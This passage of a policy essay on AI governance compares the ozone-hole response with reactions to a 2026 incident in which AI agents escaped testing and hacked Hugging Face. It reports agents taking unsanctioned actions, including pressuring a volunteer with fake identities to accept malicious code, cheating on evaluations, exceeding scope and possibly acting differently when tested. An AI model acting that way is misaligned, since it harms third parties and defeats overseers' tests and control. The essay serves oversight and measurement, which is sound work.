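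| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | Direct |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees | One of several reasons |
| 29 September | A non-profit group sues OpenAI under California's computer-access law | Direct |
| 29 September | President Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | Unclear |
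| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Direct |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Mostly separate |
| November | House members from both parties form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Partial |

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said Altman had declined to appear. He wanted developers to be liable for what their systems do, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) shows that the questioning was bipartisan by 11 September.

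WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story, reports that by early December several bills were circulating without a clear consensus on which ideas might pass. Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules. The September accord relied on auditors and what Trump called "self-policing".

### What was already under way

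The date test used for the ozone hole also works here. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration took office determined to remove AI rules but began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed intelligence officials and financial regulators. In early June Trump ordered agencies to strengthen their networks against AI attacks and invited companies to submit models for voluntary testing before release. Later that week the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted after two weeks. It also asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-July the White House was studying a proposal for an industry body that would set its own standards.

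All of this happened before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had done, so the attack did not start the American government's change of mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not bring regulation on its own, but that it followed several other "wake-up moments", including Mythos. Work on the employees' letter of 28 July may also have begun before the disclosure, since the letter concerned AI systems that build other AI systems and had well over a thousand signatures a week after the disclosure.

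Some of what happened in November had other causes. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its testers got four popular chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, promised hearings. A scandal involving the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, drove the push for stricter export controls. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two, so voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those worried about rogue agents.

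September poll results are also hard to attribute to the attack. YouGov found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 64 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Both figures are high, but without June results for the same questions, we can't tell whether opinion changed.

The attack clearly caused a narrower set of responses: the letters to OpenAI, Hawley's investigation and hearing, the lawsuits, Anthropic's search of its records, and OpenAI's decisions to delay some training and tighten its controls. The Sanders bill cites the attack but also reflects a view of superintelligence that does not depend on it. Five months is a short time in which to expect more. In October 1985, five months after the British paper, the only official response had been to invite Joseph Farman to look at some maps.

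### Hype or ordinary carelessness

Many people who heard about the attack did not believe it meant much. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects their replies, including the claim that OpenAI had staged a marketing stunt to show how powerful its models were. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but his answer is sound. OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for days, and the police became involved. That is poor advertising for a company that wants businesses to trust it with their data. Hugging Face had also reported the attack before OpenAI came forward. And if California's complaint is right that OpenAI kept most of its incidents to itself, the company was not eager for this kind of publicity.

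Kahn and Forlini acknowledge that the admission was also "a subtle brag". This is a fair suspicion about the tone of the announcement, but it is not evidence about whether the break-in happened.

Others objected to the language of intent. One critic told Platformer that statistical systems have no intent beyond the prompt that starts them. But people who worked on the incident were not claiming malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Hugging Face had to defend its servers whether or not the word "intent" applies, and many AI safety researchers had warned about systems that do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal.

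The more serious reply is that this was bad security. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, cites the software writer Martin Alderson's points that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running other people's code, and that OpenAI was probably running so many tests at once that a mistake was easy to make. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, concludes from this kind of failure that the harms come from reckless experiments, and that laboratories could avoid them with common-sense safety rules if they stopped racing towards an imagined superintelligence.

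Much of this is right, and OpenAI's own account of missed warnings supports it. But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why so many of them then attacked a third party when their assigned task was a practice puzzle. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers want) as much as security. OpenAI had some interest in saying so, because an unsolved research problem is less embarrassing than a badly run laboratory. The better evidence that alignment was at fault is that agents at Anthropic and the UK institute also attacked real targets, in tests that other people had set up.

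Newport's remedy would still help, and someone who accepts all of it can also think that stronger models will be harder to contain. The two sides differ mainly over whether ordinary care will be enough for the next generation of models. The attack cannot settle that, because OpenAI had not taken ordinary care.

### Who decides what counts as a warning shot

Digital Spirits examines why the attack on Hugging Face drew a stronger response than earlier incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks. The story made front pages but was forgotten by the new year. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Washington took little notice, although this did far more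 damage than the Hugging Face attack. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction, but the details were deep inside a 244-page document.

The essay's explanation is that the companies told everyone the July incidents mattered, and that warning shots are "engineered, human creations". This is partly right. OpenAI did call the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but not until 26 August. Its first announcement had the mild title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026), yet senior researchers and a congressman were sounding the alarm within a day or so. The story was gripping because machines had escaped, worked together and attacked somebody.

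Ozone followed a similar pattern, since the public took little notice of the British paper until NASA's maps reached the *New York Times*. In both cases, someone with authority had to explain what the evidence meant. But scientists who disagreed about the ozone hole agreed that the level of chlorine monoxide would settle the question, and they flew a plane through the hole to measure it. Experts who disagree about July 2026 have not agreed on a comparable test.

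People who want to use the incident therefore have to argue for their interpretation of it. Toner calls it a turning point, the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. Newport sees it as a symptom of recklessness. Platformer reports that some investors regard the resulting talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to shut out competitors. A politician new to the subject can find an expert for each of these views, and none of the experts can cite a measurement that would discredit the other views.

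### Rules on hacking only

Even an incident that everyone takes seriously may lead to rules for the wrong danger. The agents hacked a company, so governments may respond with better cyber defence and stiffer penalties for hacking, without addressing whether people can control more capable systems. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's commentary gives a precedent. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet and stopped a tenth of it. The shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, a sensible way to handle that kind of incident.

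Several responses fit this pattern. The industry pledge of 27 August concerned cyberattacks, the lawsuit of 29 September rests on a law against unauthorised access, and Trump's June order had already treated AI mainly as a hacking problem. Some reactions even pointed away from stricter limits on AI. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the leading American models refused requests that looked like hacking, and its chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for security. Someone who feared a loss of control would hardly have wanted this response, but it was a reasonable one to the same facts.

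Other proposals go well beyond hacking. Hawley used recent warnings about AI's existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Toner wants regular tests of the best models that companies use internally, and perhaps resident examiners like those who work inside large banks. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would expand safety incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach.

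Compulsory incident reporting is the proposal that best suits both readings. Legislators who see only a hacking problem need to know about break-ins, and those who fear a loss of control need to know how often agents ignore their limits. If companies had to report every such case in the same form, researchers would also begin to build a record long enough to show a change, as the British had at Halley by the 1980s.

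## What could serve as a visible signal for AI risk

A register of AI incidents would record harm after it had happened, whereas most published numbers about AI measure what the systems can do. Ozone scientists also had two kinds of number. They used industry's CFC output to estimate how much chlorine was on its way to the stratosphere, and ozone readings to check whether any damage had followed. CFC output rose for years while ozone over most of the world seemed unchanged.

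Measures of AI capability are closer to CFC output than to ozone loss, because they show how much a system could do if somebody misused it or if it pursued a goal its makers did not intend. Counts of agents that go beyond their instructions are closer to ozone loss. The comparison breaks down because nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system from a capability score. Rowland and Molina could work from tons of CFCs to atoms of chlorine to molecules of ozone, and although later estimates of ozone loss ranged from 2 to 16.5 per cent, the method for making them was clear.

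A good signal of either kind would share six strengths of the ozone readings, though no candidate has them all: an agreed unit, a long record, independent confirmation, a result laypeople can understand, regular recurrence and a cause that governments can regulate.

### METR's time-horizon chart

The most widely seen AI chart comes from METR. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025 and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

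METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed, and finds the point where that chance is one half. A simple version of the curve is:

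chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, commentators give a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 4 hours at 80 per cent. Setting *h* to 16 and *b* to 1 gives both:

16-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 16/16) = 50 per cent

4-hour task: 1 ÷ (1 + 4/16) = 80 per cent

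In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success threshold shows nothing about reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. His objection affects the level of the trend line more than its direction, because METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the values up to February 2026:

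| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can measure a model accurately only if it fails enough of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. NASA had the same problem in 1983, when ozone over Antarctica fell below the lowest profile in its software.

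On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when the work needs judgement. METR's staff scored test designs written by models and found none of them useful, though those by Claude Opus 5.5 came close to their standard, while those by models a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

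One of the chart's strengths is its unit, hours of human work, which a layperson can grasp at once. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each unit is the same size. Going from one minute to two and from 8 hours to 16 both count as one doubling, and nobody knows whether they are equal steps in ability. The record goes back to 2019, but METR has changed its tasks twice since March 2025, whereas the instrument at Halley hardly changed in 27 years.

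The METR graph's weakest point as a signal is independent confirmation. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR's small, biased sample of human testers and its artificial tasks, which a computer can mark and which rarely penalise mistakes. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with what happens inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers come to each task fresh, while company researchers know their own projects. But with a gap this large, a minister cannot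 use the chart to judge how much work AI does today.

The METR chart has reached a wide audience. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it closely. Companies compete for higher scores, and investors take the rising line as a reason to spend more, much as DuPont's shareholders would have welcomed a chart of rising CFC sales. A few companies build the models at the top of the chart, so governments would know whom to regulate, but no one has shown at what time horizon a model becomes dangerous.

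### Simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, which has a more obvious connection to harm. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, an agent works on its own over many steps towards a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. A map of the network could show how far the agent got, so a layperson could follow the result without understanding hacking.

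As a trusted tester, AISI can also switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, which ordinary researchers cannot do. The score therefore reflects what a model can do rather than what a company allows, but it describes a version of the model that nobody can buy. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, one already in use and one new. It covers what some agents did outside the ranges but gives no score for how far they got inside them.

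Models outgrow any fixed test. OpenAI, for example, claims that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, which leaves no room to measure further improvement. When evaluators introduce a new range, it is good practice to run the old one alongside it. Without an overlap, they cannot tell whether a change in the score comes from the models or from the new test. NASA compared its satellite with ground stations for a similar reason.

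The ranges are more independent than the time-horizon chart and more closely linked to something governments already regulate, since computer intrusion is a crime almost everywhere. However, their record is shorter. A high score would justify restricting access to a model, but because the ranges measure only one danger, a low score would not show that the model is safe. A model that is bad at hacking can still ignore its instructions.

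### How much research AI does

Some researchers worry most about a feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the work of building their successors. If that happened, every other trend would steepen. Companies have the best data, and in 2026 OpenAI began to publish some. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives its latest figures for the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own:

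| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The first line means only that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of the tasks of that length that staff gave them, but a layperson could easily read it as "AI now does nearly half of OpenAI's research". Staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs and serves models.

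OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, and this can distort the trend. Suppose agents received equal numbers of those two types of task. They would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If staff then switched to four monitoring tasks for every one of the other type, success would rise to 68 per cent without any improvement in the models:

0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 25 ≈ 68

Outsiders have done one long study inside an AI company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that the pace of progress there, measured by test scores, had very roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,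 saying that releasing it could help competitors.

That leaves others little to check. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published graph several ways and found that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the points well. The British ozone team had made a similar choice when it compressed the time axis of its graph, but anyone could obtain the Halley readings and plot them differently.

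Another proposed signal is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in late November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested using it to help pace development. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. If every company tested its models on the same hidden text, the figures would be comparable, but they would mean nothing to most people.

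A measure may not need to be visible to the public to be useful in a treaty. The Montreal Protocol set its limits in weighted tonnes of chemicals, which the ozone hole images did not show. A treaty needs a quantity that inspectors can check, while the public needs evidence of harm. Measures of AI capability look better suited to setting treaty limits than to showing the public harm.

### Ten runs out of 122

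The best candidate for the second job is the rate at which agents do things nobody authorised. AISI's August report gives the first public figure from a government tester that includes the number of runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, some of them aimed at real people. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

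The rate is 10 ÷ 122 = 0.082, or 8.2 per cent. With so few runs, chance alone could have moved it a good deal, so it needs an interval. Wilson's method, a standard one for small counts, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For AISI's runs:

(0.0977 ± 0.0512) ÷ 1.0315 = 0.045 to 0.144

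The true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. But AISI tested seven models, and they did not behave alike. It attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
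| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. Doubling the Mythos 5 runs would probably have raised the rate, even with no change in any model's behavior.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent. Agents in some runs left accounts and materials online that agents in later runs found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the task as intended, though some agents with correct instructions also went out of bounds.

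Anthropic searched its own records and found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about 2 in 100,000. That is nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate, but the two figures do not contradict each other because they count different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real companies, across many kinds of tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in hacking tests with internet access and the filters off. Neither figure measures how often AI agents misbehave in general, and a newspaper that set them side by side would mislead its readers.

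OpenAI has come closest to repeating one test on successive models. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it built an evaluation of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. The strength of that result depends on the number of attempts, because a failure that does not occur in *n* tries could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 6 per cent for 50 tries and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. The improvement may also not last. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

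Cheating on tests is a milder form of the same behaviour, and it shows how the two kinds of signal interfere. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup. The horizon changed greatly depending on how METR scored the cheating, so a loss-of-control signal made the capability signal unreliable. AISI has also reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. That finding is striking, but it can't show an upward trend because the share of tested models that cheat is already 100%. The share of runs in which each model cheated would be far more useful.

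A percentage of runs is a unit that experts can use and laypeople can understand. Governments could also act on it directly, by barring companies from releasing or using a model above a set rate. But there is almost no baseline so far, only one measurement from AISI and two from OpenAI, on different tests.

### A public incident register

A register would collect incidents that happen outside planned measurements. Each entry could give the date, the model, what the developer had authorised, what the agent did, who noticed and what harm followed. The public would see a growing list of events, which is easier to understand than a rate and closer to how people learn about plane crashes.

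Parts of a register of AI incidents already exist. OpenAI has a web page of misalignment reports, including one on the July intrusion into its own systems. 80,000 Hours keeps a list that also includes attacks on a gym-booking website and an Australian government health site. But these depend on what companies disclose and what volunteers notice. Digital Spirits points to JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig described on 1 July as apparently the first to run from start to finish without human control. Only a few specialist outlets covered it, and most people in AI policy missed it. A register with mandatory reporting would have listed it alongside the Hugging Face attack later that month.

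Victims as well as developers should be able to file reports. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. If both sides had to report, the register would have an independent check, because it would show which intrusions only the victim had noticed or admitted.

The count alone would mislead, because it would rise as people looked harder and as agents did more work. According to the Russian report, the work that agents do for each OpenAI researcher grew about elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per researcher per day. If incidents tripled while agent work grew elevenfold, the rate per day of work would be:

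3 ÷ 11 = 0.27

The incident rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters while the number of incidents in the headlines tripled. Companies would therefore have to report how much work their agents did as well as what went wrong. A register needs a denominator like Anthropic's 141,006 runs, although it should not count a short question-and-answer run the same as a week of hacking.

### Keeping the test the same

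To show whether agents are becoming more or less likely to take unsanctioned actions, evaluators would have to change only the model between tests. Each model would face the same tasks, with the same instructions, tools, time limit, internet access and safeguard settings. Reviewers would have to use the same definition of an unsanctioned action and look for such actions in the same way. Evaluators should also wipe every trace of a run before starting the next, so that agents cannot help each other.

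Developers might train new models on published tasks, deliberately or not, so evaluators would need to keep some tasks secret and compare results on the two sets. They should also test the same old model in every round, so that a change in its rate would show that the test had changed.

AISI's July figure can't simply become the first point in such a series. Since the incident, AISI has been tightening internet access in its ranges, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking more carefully that agents can solve each task as intended. Those changes are right, but each will affect the rate, so a lower figure next year would reflect them as well as any improvement in the models' safety.

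The number of runs matters too. Four bad runs in another 122 would be 3.3 per cent, less than half the July rate, but chance could easily produce the difference. Evaluators who wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real halving from 8.2 to 4.1 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, would need this many runs in each round:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.082 × 0.918 + 0.041 × 0.959) ÷ 0.041² ≈ 534

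Detecting a doubling would take about 250 runs. These figures assume independent runs and a single model, so a round that compared seven models properly would take a few thousand. That is a lot of computing for a hacking range, but companies already run far more tests, according to Anthropic's records.

Evaluators could follow NASA's series of matching ozone maps by drawing a grid of 100 squares for each model in each round and arranging the grids by date. At AISI's rate, eight squares would be dark, and pale shading could extend the patch to 14 to show the top of the interval. Readers unfamiliar with Wilson's method could see whether the dark patch was growing, and that the difference between six and eight dark squares was too small to argue about.

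A second row could use the same 100 squares to show the share of tasks each model completed. The two rows might move in opposite directions, as OpenAI claims they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Readers would have grounds for some relief if only the first row improved, and for alarm if both patches grew. They cannot make that comparison when the charts of capability and misconduct are in different reports.

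Grids might still fail to interest anyone. Digital Spirits calls the hope that capability graphs will mean something to decision makers the "trend line trap", since few of them know much about computers. Each grid could include a sentence explaining what one dark square represents. For July 2026, it might describe the volunteer who refused the malicious code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* introduced general readers to the same episode and gave the figures of 19 actions and 122 runs. A story about one person gives people a reason to look at the chart, which can keep them from mistaking that story for a trend.

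### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Unlike ozone, an AI model might behave differently when it is being measured. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or it could act recklessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. AISI could not tell which applied in July. Its technical report, quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than in a test.

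Evaluators have some ways of checking whether test results can be trusted. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning during its 2025 evaluation. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. This method works only if evaluators can see the reasoning and the reasoning is honest. A stronger check would compare how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it does so in logs of its work inside the company. If the two rates stayed close from one model to the next, the test would deserve more trust. AISI reports no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, but nobody has searched ordinary use as thoroughly.

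The companies that build the models also control much of the evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, with software that OpenAI had helped to design and 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' neutral version. Both scores were genuine, and OpenAI's announcement led with the higher one. Outside evaluators also work under the companies' terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR signed off on the final text and disclosed the arrangement each time, which is more than many auditors do, but readers still cannot know what a company would have refused to publish.

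Outside evaluators are slowly gaining access to AI companies. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluators. Mother Jones points out that such access remains at the companies' discretion. AISI has a better claim to independence, but it designed the test that went wrong in July, and it has asked METR for an outside review. The 1986 ozone assessment solved a similar problem because governments on both sides of the dispute sponsored it. An AI testing programme that several governments and companies paid for, with results no sponsor could edit, would be harder to dismiss.

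Sceptics can also say that AISI staged the behaviour, since it opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and gave agents a hacking task before reporting that they had hacked. AISI concedes that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It replies that nobody told an agent to deceive anyone, and that in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

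A sceptic does not have to accept that, so it would be better to agree on the terms of the test beforehand. Evaluators could publish the test conditions, state what result would count as evidence, and let critics propose their own version before anyone runs the test. They could also run the same model with and without its filters. If Mythos 5 overstepped in a fifth of runs without filters and in none with them, the sceptics would be right that the public product was safer than the headline suggested, and companies would have evidence for not running unfiltered models with an open internet connection. If the rate barely changed, sceptics would find it much harder to call the result staged.

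## Whether a visible signal would be enough for an AI agreement

Even if evaluators produced a measure of AI misbehaviour that sceptics accepted and the public understood, governments would still have to agree on how to respond. Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention when the ozone hole reached the newspapers in late 1985. By the time they met in Montreal, they also had a joint scientific assessment, a short list of producers, the prospect of substitutes, estimates that the benefits would far exceed the costs, and a plan to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They have only some of these for AI.

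### The Montreal Protocol as a blueprint

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin run a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns about the social effects of technology. In their episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), they present the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can restrain a technology even when no company or country wants to go first. Harris imagines "something like a Montreal Protocol for AI" and hopes the example will weaken the belief that nobody can stop the AI race.

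Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole, told the podcast Your Undivided Attention that people could solve the ozone problem because it was personal, perceptible and practical. They feared skin cancer, scientists could show them ozone falling, and other chemicals could replace CFCs. She called the hole a "massive driver", but said she did not know whether anything would have happened if Americans had not given up CFC sprays in the 1970s.

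Solomon was less hopeful about AI. CFC makers could at least imagine selling a replacement. She thinks AI companies are focused on the enormous sums they could make, so the public would have to push harder, and about a technology most people do not understand. Some of that pressure exists. In the LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) notes that majorities in every American political party think AI is developing too fast, but lists many possible reasons, from electricity use to lost jobs. A treaty against loss of control would address few of them.

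Most countries joined the Montreal Protocol after 1987, many only after richer countries had agreed to pay. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast wrongly says that representatives of all 198 UN member nations came together to sign that year. The mistake changes the lesson, because a treaty modelled on what actually happened could start with the countries that make the technology. Solomon understates the original treaty when she recalls it as a freeze with a hope of later cuts. The text already scheduled a cut of half by 1998.

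Other writers also draw on other treaties and international agencies. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts Montreal among his precedents but also draws on arms control. His *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Look to the Skies*, a Regroup Playbook newsletter article, recommends the UN aviation agency that grew out of a wartime conference in Chicago, on the grounds that governments restricted nuclear technology from the start, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

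Each precedent for an AI agreement implies a different view of the danger. Arms control suits a weapon that one state might use to dominate another, and aviation rules suit a useful product that sometimes crashes. The Montreal Protocol suits a product that harms its makers' own countries along with everyone else.

### Many proposals and no framework treaty

AI has no equivalent of the Vienna Convention. The closest treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China took no part in negotiating it. Existing arms treaties are no substitute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and an inspection system, but as Sofi (2026) explains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests.

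Governments have begun to propose agreements closer to the Vienna Convention. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Regroup Playbook, Singapore suggested a framework convention on AI and Türkiye a UN convention. That month, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint call for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN institution to convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call had 22 endorsements at its launch, is not binding and leaves the thresholds open.

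The United States, China, Britain and France were not on that list. This is the largest difference from the 1980s, when the Toronto group that wanted controls on CFCs included the United States, home of the largest producer. Most of the countries asking for controls on AI do not build the most powerful systems.

According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed after their September summit on a way to tell each other about AI incidents and on a dialogue in November. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Such agreements help when something has gone wrong, but they don't limit what either country builds. At the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control. Days later Trump announced the White House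 accord, in which companies promised to monitor their own models, check that monitoring with a separate team, hire outside auditors and give an independent board oversight.

The accord might still grow into something firmer, but voluntary promises create much less pressure for that than the American ban on CFC sprays did for the ozone treaty. The ban gave American companies a reason to want their foreign competitors bound too. The European Union has binding AI legislation, but few of the leading developers are European.

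The Indian Express article also describes the response to cyberattacks. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. UNEP took about as long to get from its first ozone plan in 1977 to a treaty with limits, but the UN group's next round ended in deadlock, and the permanent forum that now exists is still non-binding. Many cyberattacks made front-page news in those years, so alarming events do not by themselves produce an agreement.

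### Assessments without a common model

AI also has joint assessments. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, and the UN has since launched an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. As in the Blue Books, the 1986 ozone assessment, experts from many countries set out where they agree and disagree.

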